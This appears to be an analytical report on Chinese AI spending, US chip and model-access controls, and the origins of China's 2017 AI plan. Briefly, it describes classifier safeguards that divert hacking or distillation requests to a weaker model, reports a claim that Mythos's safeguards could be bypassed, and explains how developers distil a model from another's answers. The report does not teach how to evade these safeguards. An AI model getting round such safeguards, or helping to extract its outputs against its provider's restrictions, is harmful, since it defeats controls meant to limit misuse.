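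| Q3 2026 | 50.5 | 81.4 | Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max |

Tencent made almost half of its 2024 investment in the last three months of the year. R1 cannot have caused this, because DeepSeek released it in January 2025. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, but for o1 to be the cause, Tencent would have had to decide to invest, order equipment and take delivery very quickly. It is more plausible that Tencent gradually changed its mind about investment during the two years after ChatGPT's release.

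DeepSeek's R1 had a clearer effect on spending plans. In February 2025, a month after its release, Alibaba announced that it would invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. In March, Tencent said that capital expenditure would rise to a "low teens" percentage of its revenue. Fortune (2025) linked investors' interest in Tencent's AI plans to two domestic factors, its rivalry with Alibaba and the emergence of DeepSeek, which had "galvanized development".

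But Tencent's capital expenditure then fell for three quarters in a row and totalled 79.2 billion yuan for the year, or 10.5% of revenue. Even 11% would have required about 83 billion. Reuters' *Tencent pledges higher AI investment in 2026 after chip curbs* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged it had been unable to get enough advanced chips. Tencent was still interested in AI, so the fall in capital expenditure is not evidence that R1 reduced its enthusiasm.

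Alibaba's three-year plan shows a similar gap between announcements and spending. In November 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called the planned 380 billion yuan "a bit conservative" and said he did not expect an AI bubble within three years, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Quarterly Profit Halves on Heavy AI Investment, Consumer Subsidies*. But capital expenditure fell in that quarter and the next. From April 2025 to March 2026 it totaled 126 billion yuan, almost exactly a third of the original plan. Spending then accelerated to 118 billion yuan over the following six months, bringing the total to about 64% of the plan halfway through the three years. That percentage slightly overstates progress because the quarterly figures include some spending outside AI and cloud.

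In September 2026, Alibaba set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032, according to *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* in The Straits Times. SemiAnalysis expects Alibaba to have about 3.9 gigawatts in China at the end of 2026.

### What the timing can show

The jump in the second quarter of 2026 is the best candidate for a response to a foreign release, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. In early May, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported that ByteDance had increased its spending plan for the year, partly because of the rising cost of memory chips. Part of the increase would therefore only have paid for the same equipment at higher prices. On 18 March, before Anthropic's announcement, Tencent had promised to spend more, and its capital expenditure was already rising.

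Alibaba attributed the increase in the September quarter to faster expansion of its computing capacity, higher component prices, and an expectation that customers' AI agents would need more ordinary processors. It also cited fluctuations in its purchasing cycle, which are a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from a single quarter. Alibaba's spending fell by one-fourth between June and September, just as Kimi K3 and its own Qwen3.8-Max came out.

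Release dates can rule out some causes of a change in spending. R1, for example, came out too late to explain Tencent's spending in late 2024. Dates are much less useful for identifying the actual cause, because leading laboratories now release models so often that any change in spending will closely follow a release. The second quarter of 2026 alone had two major American releases and two Chinese ones.

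Executives' comparisons are better evidence that foreign products matter. In November 2026 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, asked investors to give Xiaowei, the AI assistant in WeChat, about 18 months and predicted that it would at some point be as powerful as Meta's Muse (第一财经, *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值*, 2026). Lau was using an American product to describe what Tencent's spending should achieve. But domestic demand is now a separate reason to spend. WorkBuddy, Tencent's AI agent for office work, had more than 10 million daily users and was earning money at a rate of over $500 million a year.

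### Comparison with American spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital expenditure of up to $725 billion in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance gets $37.6b loan, Asia's second-largest in 2026* (2026). That is about seven times SemiAnalysis's forecast for the four Chinese companies. The forecast may be too low. If ByteDance spends $70 billion, and Alibaba and Tencent spend as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, the three will together spend about $136 billion. The American companies would still spend more than five times as much.

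Both totals count all long-lived assets, including some unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses and Tencent's offices. They also omit some spending on AI. ByteDance rents almost all its data centres, so its landlords pay for the buildings. This omitted spending could become very large if ByteDance goes ahead with its reported plans in Inner Mongolia. Ekonomim's *TikTok’un sahibi ByteDance’tan Çin’de dev yatırım* describes preliminary talks with local suppliers about 5 to 6 gigawatts of new capacity, at a total cost of 800 to 960 billion yuan. This would roughly double ByteDance's capacity in China.

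Tencent's capital expenditure figures also exclude advance payments for computing. Its free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and investment, was −69.1 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026 and would have been +16.9 billion without these payments, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026). The payments were therefore 86 billion yuan, more than the quarter's capital expenditure. Tencent counts them as operating costs in its cash flow, so they come on top of the 65.1 billion yuan it paid for capital expenditure. Some of the 86 billion may become capital expenditure later, when the equipment arrives.

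China's disadvantage looks smaller when measured by data-centre capacity. SemiAnalysis counts more than 24 gigawatts of completed capacity in China and expects 56 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2026. But this ratio of just over two to one includes data centres from before the AI boom and does not account for which chips are installed.

AI spending has also begun to strain the Chinese companies' finances. They could once easily pay for it out of their own revenue, but ByteDance has now arranged a $29.6 billion loan, and Alibaba launched a $10 billion share sale in August. Tencent had 107 billion yuan more cash than debt at the end of 2025. By September 2026 it had 13.7 billion yuan more debt than cash, according to HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落* (2026). Lenders are still willing to lend. ByteDance originally sought only $20 billion and received orders for more than $30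 billion.

### The limit on chips

US export controls limit which chips Chinese technology companies can buy, however much they spend. The controls of October 2022 also covered some of the equipment needed to make advanced chips, so Chinese manufacturers could not easily replace the missing imports. A year later, the United States also banned sales to China of the weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, including the H800.

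Goldman Sachs found in July 2026 that Chinese customers were moving into new data centres more slowly than expected, partly because both imported and domestic chips were scarce.

Chinese companies can buy domestic AI chips, which Goldman expected to make up more than half of the AI chips shipped in China in 2026. But the same amount of computing power costs two to four times as much with domestic chips as with imported ones. Domestic chips also deliver only 10% to 30% as much computing per unit of electricity. A server with Huawei's 910B or 910C chips produces between a sixth and a third as many tokens a day as one with Nvidia's H800.

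These differences make capital expenditure a less reliable measure of progress. ByteDance has shifted more of its budget to domestic chips, partly to reduce its exposure to American rules and partly because the Chinese government wants companies to buy them. If it replaces imported chips with domestic ones, its spending can rise sharply while its computing power hardly grows.

Domestic chips are better suited to inference, which means running a finished model for users, than to training. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said the chips already ran efficient models such as the company's Hy4 flash well and could process far more tokens than Tencent had imagined a year earlier. Tencent has an interest in reassuring investors, but its cloud revenue grew 35% in the third quarter. Alibaba and Baidu are developing their own chips. Baidu expects its M100, designed for inference, to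 be ready for volume production by the end of 2026, and Alibaba plans to sell a new processor from early 2027.

Companies have relied on data centres abroad to train AI models. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains* reported in 2025 that Tencent was using Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips overseas, while limited chip supply held back its growth in mainland China. Operating abroad let the company use chips it could not legally import.

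The United States moved to close this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). Shares in Tencent and other Chinese cloud companies fell on the news. Lau said that advanced computing was now scarcer, whether a company rented it abroad or built its own data centre, and that Tencent's next model might take longer as a result.

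A company that depends entirely on its models for income has more to lose. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas Nvidia chips. American laboratories currently release several major models a year, so Moonshot would fall further behind with each one even if it responded immediately.

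The rule has not reduced Tencent's budget. Mitchell expects quarterly cash spending to stay near its peak through 2027 and then decline. Lau argued that the infrastructure would still be useful in 2028, when equipment should also be much cheaper. HK01 also reports that Tencent expects the rule to speed up the move to domestic chips. American controls therefore seem to affect what Chinese companies buy, and how soon they can train new models, more than how much they are willing to spend.

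### Competing on price and release speed

Companies with too few chips to match the best American model can instead sell a slightly weaker one for much less. In the summer of 2026, a complex task in Artificial Analysis's tests cost $0.03 with DeepSeek's V4 Flash and $3.15 with Claude Fable 5, according to the Los Angeles Times. Some of this cost advantage comes from efficient design. For example, Moonshot's and Alibaba's largest models have more than 2 trillion parameters but use only some of them at a time.

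American companies responded with lower prices. At the end of July OpenAI announced price cuts of 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and Anthropic later abandoned a planned price rise for Claude Sonnet 5. The Business Times attributes the pressure on prices to Chinese competition. Models also cost less to run as hardware and software improve, so OpenAI might have made some cuts anyway, but falling costs don't explain Anthropic's change of plan as well.

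Because their prices are low, Chinese AI companies have a larger share of users than of revenue. In August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese. But Chinese models received the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories. Customers often combine Chinese and foreign models. Dermot McGrath, who runs a consultancy in Shanghai, used Anthropic's Claude Code to plan research on hundreds of companies and DeepSeek to carry it out.

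Chinese companies also compete with one another on price, in what Rob Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence calls a "brutal price war". Large companies can survive it longest because their other businesses cover the losses. Tencent spent 18 billion yuan on new AI products in 2025 and expected to more than double that in 2026, according to KrASIA's *Tencent beats Q4 expectations, but rising AI costs weigh on outlook* (2026). Its adjusted operating profit fell 6% in the third quarter of 2026, but would have risen 8% without those products. ByteDance's profit for the first half of the year fell slightly, to $20 billion, even though revenue grew around 30%, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*.

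A short interval between an American and a Chinese release is weak evidence that one caused the other. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 a week after Fable 5, which was too little time to train the model. At most, Zhipu could have moved the launch date in response. Competition among Chinese companies gives them reason enough to hurry, since DeepSeek's low prices can make a slightly older model hard to sell.

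Chinese developers released 16 models in a single month that autumn, led by DeepSeek and Xiaomi, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited by NDTV Profit. The count does not distinguish frontier models from small or specialised ones, so it shows how active the developers were but cannot show how quickly they were advancing. They had trained all 16 models before the American rule on overseas data centres took effect. At the time of the releases, Dario Amodei of Anthropic was urging the industry to slow down because safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's abilities. A DeepSeek engineer who had worked on the V4.1 models rejected a slowdown and did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable.

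## Restricted access to American models and the turn to domestic suppliers

OpenAI never offered ChatGPT in China, but Chinese companies could still imitate it because much of the research behind it was public and developers who gained access to the chatbot could study its answers. Anthropic gave imitators far less material when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, describing what the model could do but letting only selected organisations use it. Chinese developers could not train their own models on its answers, and Chinese security teams could not use it to look for flaws in their software.

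Chinese laboratories also had no obvious new technique to copy. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic said that some of the model's hacking abilities had emerged from general improvements, without deliberate training. To match them, a Chinese laboratory would probably have to build a better model overall.

### Project Glasswing and the refused request

Anthropic wanted defenders to fix software flaws before attackers had a model as good as Mythos Preview. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners for this work, none of them Chinese. They include Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. It said such cyber capabilities were another reason for the United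 States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. Leaving out Chinese companies was consistent with that aim and with Anthropic's existing ban on selling to them.

Later in April, at a Carnegie Endowment conference in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic staff to change the policy so that China could use Mythos. They refused. This account comes from *美中AI競爭升溫 紐時：中國智庫爭取Anthropic開放模型遭拒* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report by the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times. Governments often use such unofficial meetings to test an idea before formal talks, but the account does not establish that the request came from Beijing. By August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) was describing China as promoting open AI to the world while privately fearing Mythos, a closed American model.

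Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join the programme, but the expansion did not include China.

### Fears about defence and about falling behind

Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC, whose commentary ChinaTalk translated, worried most about unequal access to information on software flaws. Chinese banks, hospitals, energy companies and government offices rely on open-source software and common operating systems, in which Mythos had already found serious flaws. Glasswing's members could learn of these flaws and repair their systems early, while Chinese suppliers would have to find them on their own, which would cost more and leave critical systems exposed for longer. IDC also expected the members to improve their security technology faster because they could share research with one another.

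For open-source software, this disadvantage lasts mainly until someone publishes a fix. A Chinese bank can then install the same update as an American one. By the time Anthropic announced the project, maintainers had fixed the three flaws it used as its main examples, including one that had survived for 27 years in the operating system OpenBSD. Many other fixes took longer. In a May update, Anthropic said it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the limit on progress was now how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. Glasswing members probably knew about some of those flaws for weeks before Chinese users could do anything about them.

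Closed software made in China is a harder case, and IDC mostly leaves it out of its argument. Glasswing's members use the model on their own systems and on open-source code, so they have little reason to check a Chinese company's private code. An attacker with a similar model would have a strong incentive to examine that code.

Not every Chinese specialist objected to the programme. A security researcher who spoke anonymously to the technology outlet X.PIN thought Mythos would let people with little skill carry out attacks that had once taken experts months, and that it therefore made sense to let large companies check their systems first.

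Founder Park, a Chinese publication for entrepreneurs, was more worried about the future of the AI business. It argued that ChatGPT had led people to assume that laboratories would sell their best models to everyone. A laboratory whose model can find dangerous flaws might earn more by protecting a few chosen customers, which the article compared to collecting protection money. If the best models were no longer on sale, lagging laboratories could not distill them and would struggle even to learn how they solved problems. According to the article, the confident prediction that Chinese companies would soon catch up depended on the best models staying on sale, which it expected to end soon.

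Founder Park allowed that American laboratories might still need to sell their best models to keep growing. Nine weeks later, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, on sale at $50 per million output tokens, compared with $125 for Mythos Preview. But Anthropic also added safeguards intended to stop competitors from learning from Fable 5.

Chinese security companies, meanwhile, saw customers who needed an alternative. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360 Security Technology, had a competing product claimed to have found 3,432 vulnerabilities. This total is hard to compare with Anthropic's, which counts only serious flaws, and it does not show how many of the vulnerabilities were new or how many the software's maintainers confirmed.

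Open-weight models gave Chinese defenders another partial substitute. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. In the simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. A Chinese security team could therefore use K3 to find some weaknesses in its own network, but would probably miss some that a team with an American model would find.

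### The US licensing order

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government cut off access to it and to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed for Glasswing's members. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that both models were subject to export controls outside the United States and for all foreign persons inside it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the ban included the company's foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at short notice, it disabled both models for everyone.

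The government relaxed the order in two stages. Fortune (2026) reported that a 26 June letter let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again but did not mention any change for Fable 5. The Commerce Department ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that access returned the next day.

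| From | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Glasswing members | The public in supported countries |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | A small approved group | No customers |
| 1 July | Approved organisations | The public in supported countries |

An official told Axios that the order was issued because another company had claimed it could bypass Mythos's safeguards and the administration had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. This stated reason did not involve China, but according to AInauten's *China may have accessed Mythos*, Semafor reported that suspected access to the model by a China-linked group had also influenced the decision. The White House had not confirmed this.

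The order officially changed nothing for people in China, because Anthropic already excluded them, but it also cut off America's allies for almost three weeks. Security specialists from partner countries were among those who lost access, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

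The order also set a legal precedent. In January 2025 the Biden administration had placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, but the Trump administration withdrew that rule before its main obligations took effect. Until June 2026, a foreigner's use of American software over the internet had not generally counted as an export. Woodward and Rogoyski cite legal commentators who called the order the first enforcement of export controls against access to a running AI model. The government will probably now consider the same step for other companies' models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners at first.

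Zhipu released the open-weight GLM-5.2 on 16 June, when nobody without the American government's approval could count on regaining access to Fable 5. Zhipu must have trained the model well before the order, so the timing was mostly luck. But customers who had just lost access to an American model could download a Chinese one that its developer could not switch off. *Anthropic’s retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI* (Thorbecke, 2026) argued that Chinese laboratories, which were already cheaper, could now present themselves as more reliable too.

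### Fable 5's restrictions on building competing models

The restrictions built into Fable 5 lasted longer than the licensing order and affected Chinese laboratories more directly. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, check requests for signs of misuse. If they detect a request related to hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it. Anthropic said more than 95% of sessions involved no switch. It justified the distillation safeguard by citing earlier attempts to use Claude to train competing models in authoritarian countries, and warned that such models could spread dangerous abilities without safeguards.

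Anthropic also restricted help with developing frontier language models. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert accepted Anthropic's right to filter hacking and biology, but called this restriction the damaging part of its safety policy. Researchers outside China objected too, since they also study how to build language models. Shen (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* that Anthropic withdrew part of its enforcement plan within days. In the changelog of its *System Card* (2026), dated 11 June, Anthropic likewise refers to the earlier description as the "initial version" of these safeguards.

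Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told Shen that Chinese developers might now find it nearly impossible to use Fable 5, Anthropic's latest model, to speed up their work. Its classifiers would barely affect a programmer who wanted help with an ordinary website. Anthropic had closed Mythos Preview to both customers and imitators, but it designed Fable 5 to serve customers without helping developers who wanted to copy it.

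### How distillation ties Chinese progress to American releases

To distill a strong model, known as the teacher, a developer collects its answers to a large number of prompts and trains another model, the student, to produce similar ones. In the simplest version, the training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

loss = −Σ log p(next token of the teacher's answer | the prompt and the answer so far)

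Here p is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write the teacher's whole answer.

Distillation costs little because the teacher's developer has already spent the money to find out how to make a model reason well or repair a program, and the student can learn from the finished examples. The student cannot learn much about tasks that the prompts leave out, and copying weak answers is of little use. A better American model therefore gives Chinese developers better training material, as long as they can obtain its answers. MiniMax's quick switch to a newly released Claude model is an example, if Anthropic's account is right.

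Distillation mainly helps with post-training, the later stage of training. Pretraining first gives a model its general knowledge and takes enormous amounts of text and computing power. Post-training then improves the model's performance on particular tasks, often with far fewer examples. Chan said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that measures against distillation would therefore affect updates to existing models sooner, while limits on computing power would do more to delay the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models.

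The numbers in Anthropic's February 2026 accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax fit this division. At 2,000 tokens each, which is only a guess, the 16 million alleged exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, whereas developers pretrain large models on trillions. The exchanges could not have replaced pretraining, but 16 million good answers could make a large difference to post-training.

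### The charges against Moonshot and the replies

The US government took up the companies' complaint in 2026. In April, the State Department ordered its diplomats to draw attention to what it said was widespread Chinese theft from American AI laboratories. The department argued in its cable that distilled models could match the originals on selected benchmarks but not their full performance.

The accusation became much more specific after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, a senior White House technology official, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to develop K3. He also said the company had used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering sanctioning Moonshot and putting it on a trade blacklist, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's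 Fable*. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the claims "entirely unfounded" and said China respected intellectual property. Moonshot told National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, that K3's improvement came from original changes to its architecture.

In September Anthropic said it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. That is about 12 times the February figure, although some of the increase may come from better detection or a longer period. OpenAI said separately that it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, and linked part of that attempt to people associated with Moonshot.

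Kratsios's statement about K3 did not describe the information it was based on. Moonshot's reply does not settle the matter, because a company can change a model's architecture and also train it on another model's answers.

The release dates limit how much K3 can owe to Fable 5. Anthropic's customers could use Fable 5 for about three days in June, and then for another 15 days before K3's launch on 16 July:

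3 + 15 = 18 days

Moonshot must have planned and largely pretrained a 2.8-trillion-parameter model before Fable 5 existed. It could have used Fable's answers in the final stages of post-training, or in work between the launch and the release of the weights later that month. Fable 5 could therefore explain at most some of K3's final refinement, unless someone had obtained earlier access to a model of the same class. If Moonshot did distill Fable 5 in that time, Anthropic's new safeguards worked much less well than Chan expected.

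Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reported the sanctions threat alongside the view of Semafor's technology editor, who doubted that the government could prevent this kind of copying. The editor argued that nobody can stop software at a border and that stronger defences were the better answer.

### How much distillation contributes

No one outside the companies has measured how much distillation contributes to a Chinese frontier model. That would require training two versions of the same model, one with answers from foreign models and one without. The existing evidence is indirect and mixed.

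The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much distillation helped a developer. In February, Anthropic attributed nearly 80% of them to MiniMax and less than 1% to DeepSeek, yet DeepSeek was the more influential developer. A few well-chosen prompts may also be more useful than millions of ordinary ones. The September list seems to match China's best laboratories more closely, since Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu had all released models near the frontier that summer. Distillation may have helped them get there, or the strongest developers may simply do more of everything, including distillation.

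Better evidence comes from what happened when distillation became harder. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed that date. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. The new American rule on overseas data centres took effect only on 19 November, so it probably contributed little to the initial delay, though it could delay the release further. Another source said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead.

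These accounts are more convincing than Anthropic's figures in one respect, because they come from people familiar with the Chinese companies and describe a setback for those companies. However, the sources are few and anonymous, and large models often run late for other reasons. Zhipu also released GLM-5.4 that month by improving an existing model of 750 billion parameters, a quarter of the planned size of GLM-5.5. The company credited GLM-5.4's performance to a new design.

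ChinaTalk's earlier estimate implies that Chinese laboratories save about seven months in total by following American ones. That total includes the benefit of copying proven methods as well as distillation, so a few months is a reasonable upper guess for what distillation now contributes. Distillation could quickly become more important if American laboratories make further advances in post-training, or less important if Google, Meta and others protect their models as Anthropic has.

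### Whether US restrictions produced China's open-weight models

Commentators often argue that American restrictions pushed Chinese companies into publishing their models' weights. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They counted forks on GitHub, the main website where programmers share code. A fork is a copy of a public project that a developer makes to use or change it.

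They looked at a period of five weeks around each of four American policy events. One was the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which funded American chipmaking, and the other three were chip controls announced in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. For projects related to language models, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project in the group of developers associated with China and by 0.012 in the group associated with the United States:

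0.143 − 0.012 = 0.131 extra forks per project per week

That is about one more fork per project every seven or eight weeks. Jin and colleagues made the same comparison for projects unrelated to language models and subtracted the result, to remove any general rise in Chinese activity. The difference between the countries was largest around the events that restricted advanced chips.

The method for identifying Chinese developers is weak. Jin and colleagues did not know where each developer was, so they assigned forks made at or before hour 17 of the day to China and later ones to the United States. This puts 18 of 24 hours in the Chinese group. GitHub records times in UTC, and if the researchers used those times unchanged, the Chinese group also contains the whole European working day and the morning on the American east coast. A rise in European interest in open models would then look like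 a rise in Chinese interest.

Other events could also have affected the results. DeepSeek released V3, an important open-weight model, in December 2024, within five weeks of that month's chip controls. Developers would have copied projects connected with it even if Washington had not changed its rules. Jin and colleagues describe an association, not a proven effect.

Even a perfect result would not explain why Alibaba or Moonshot decided to give away the weights of a model that had cost a great deal to train, because a fork shows only that a programmer wanted to use open software. The study also provides little evidence about Anthropic's ban or the order of June 2026, since none of the four events it covers restricted access to American models.

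China's support for open-source software also began before the chip controls, though the controls may have strengthened it. The government's 2015 Internet Plus strategy encouraged open innovation, and the national five-year plan published in 2021 supported open-source communities.

Open weights also make commercial sense for a company trying to catch up. Developers who would hesitate to send their data to an unfamiliar Chinese company can run the model on their own computers. Others improve the model and build products around it at no cost to the company that released it. According to NDTV Profit, DeepSeek and its competitors have built their following this way. A company can choose this strategy for business reasons alone, as Meta showed when it published the weights of Llama 2 in 2023 although no government had denied it chips.

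Losing access to American models does not in itself favour open ones. OpenAI's API block in 2024, for example, created demand for domestic suppliers but left them free to decide whether to publish their weights. After the block, Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu offered free tokens on their own services, which a company can do equally well with a closed model.

The order of June 2026 gave customers outside China a stronger reason to prefer open weights. They could keep using a model already on their own computers even if a Chinese company withdrew its closed service as suddenly as Fable 5 had disappeared. Fortune (2026) predicted that the order would increase the use of open models, including those from DeepSeek and Moonshot. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation, where Europe, Russia and China paid for their own systems because the United States might deny them its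 GPS signal. They also warn that open models offer only partial protection, since Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing future versions.

The order can hardly explain the original turn to open weights, because Alibaba had already released more than 100 open models from one family in 2024. Chip controls may explain some of it indirectly. A Chinese company with too few advanced chips cannot easily serve millions of foreign customers. If it publishes the weights, cloud companies abroad can run the model on chips that the Chinese company cannot buy. It earns less from each user but reaches many people it could not otherwise serve.

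## National plans and state funding

Chinese officials set out to build a domestic AI industry long before the United States restricted China's access to chips and models. The State Council's 2017 AI plan listed high-end chips among China's weaknesses, five years before the American chip controls of October 2022. The best-known claim about foreign AI and Chinese policy is that AlphaGo was China's "Sputnik moment" and led the government to write the 2017 plan.

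### How a foreign event gets into a plan

A foreign model cannot change a Chinese plan until someone turns it into a proposal that the leadership accepts. The process usually has six stages:

1. Senior scientists send the leadership a study or a proposal.
2. Leaders write comments on it, or ask experts to brief them.
3. Ministries draft a plan with the experts' help.
4. The leadership approves the plan and the State Council issues it.
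5. Ministries and local governments write their own versions.
6. Governments and state-backed funds put up money and try to attract private investors.

The Politburo holds a study session roughly every six weeks, always with a lecture by an outside expert, according to the translator of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The legislature's Standing Committee hears similar lectures, such as the one on AI in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018).

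The effect of a foreign event on a national plan depends on when the event happens. If it comes before anyone has proposed a plan, it can lead to one that would not otherwise exist. If it comes while officials are drafting the plan, it can speed up the work or change the content. If it comes after publication, it can only bring the plan more attention and money.

### The case for AlphaGo as China's Sputnik moment

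DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2026), recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016 came a decade before many experts had thought possible. People in China have played Go for more than 2,500 years, and the Beijing venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee wrote that more than 280 million people there watched the five games. His 2018 book, *AI Superpowers*, which gives this figure, popularised the Sputnik comparison.

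Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford University, found that Chinese searches for "artificial intelligence" jumped after the match, according to Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* (2019). Elsa Kania, a specialist in Chinese military technology, thought the result also mattered to the military. Because Go's strategy resembles that of war, a program's mastery of the game suggested that AI might one day help commanders make decisions.

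The most direct testimony comes from two unnamed professors who had advised the government on AI. They told the New York Times in July 2017 that Lee Sedol's defeat had profoundly affected Chinese politicians and helped bring new money into the field. AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030* (2017) reprints the story. Quartz and CNAS's *China and the US are battling* (2017) soon repeated the same testimony, so the many articles that make the claim rely on few witnesses.

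The dates seem to support the professors' account. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in late May 2017, and the State Council published its plan on 20 July. China's share of global venture funding for AI start-ups also rose, from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, when it overtook the American share for the first time.

Lee, who runs a venture fund, describes the money as a response to the government's call, but the funding figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear. More than half of 2017 had passed when the plan came out. A few very large deals also produced most of the increase, whereas a national rush into AI would normally produce many small deals as well. The market research firm ABI Research counted nearly $5 billion for Chinese AI start-ups in 2017 from only 19 investments, compared with $4.4 billion from 155 investments in the United States. The average deal was therefore worth about $260 million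 in China and $28 million in the United States.

### The drafting of the 2017 plan

The plan's origins predate AlphaGo's rise to fame. Wu Fei, a computer scientist at Zhejiang University, traced them with dates in his lecture slides, *交叉汇聚推动人工智能创新发展* (吴飞, 2019). The science ministry gave its own account at a press briefing the day after the plan came out (State Council Information Office, 2017). The table combines the two accounts and adds foreign events that might have mattered.

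| Date | Step in China | Foreign event |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Three senior engineers, including Pan Yunhe of Zhejiang University, discuss "AI 2.0" | |
| 21 December 2015 | The Chinese Academy of Engineering approves a study of AI 2.0, led by Pan | |
| 15 March 2016 | | AlphaGo completes its 4–1 victory over Lee Sedol |
| 22 March 2016 | The study begins, and its members decide to propose a national programme | |
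| Mid-May 2016 | They submit the proposal | |
| July 2016 | The leadership responds favourably | |
| September 2016 | An expert committee on the plan starts work | |
| Late 2016 | | The Obama administration publishes three reports on AI |
| Late May 2017 | | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| 8 July 2017 | Officials complete the plan | |
| 20 July 2017 | The State Council publishes it | |

Ke Jie's defeat came too late to have produced the plan. Officials had been working on it for about a year and finished it six weeks after the match. The text also had to pass through meetings of the State Council and the Politburo Standing Committee, either in those six weeks or before the match.

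Lee Sedol's defeat came early enough to influence the plan, but it did not start the process. The academy had approved its study in December 2015, a month before DeepMind revealed that AlphaGo existed. Synced's *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China’s New Generation of AI* describes a later article by Chinese AI researchers, many of whom had helped with the plan. That article dates the plan to 2015–2030. Participants have an interest in appearing far-sighted, but the date of the academy's approval doesn't depend on their memories.

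The best evidence that AlphaGo hastened the plan is that on 22 March 2016, one week after the match and on the opening day of the academy's study, the study's members decided to send the leadership a proposal. The study did not formally end until April 2018. If they had waited until then, and the drafting had taken just as long, the plan would have appeared in mid-2019, almost two years later than it did.

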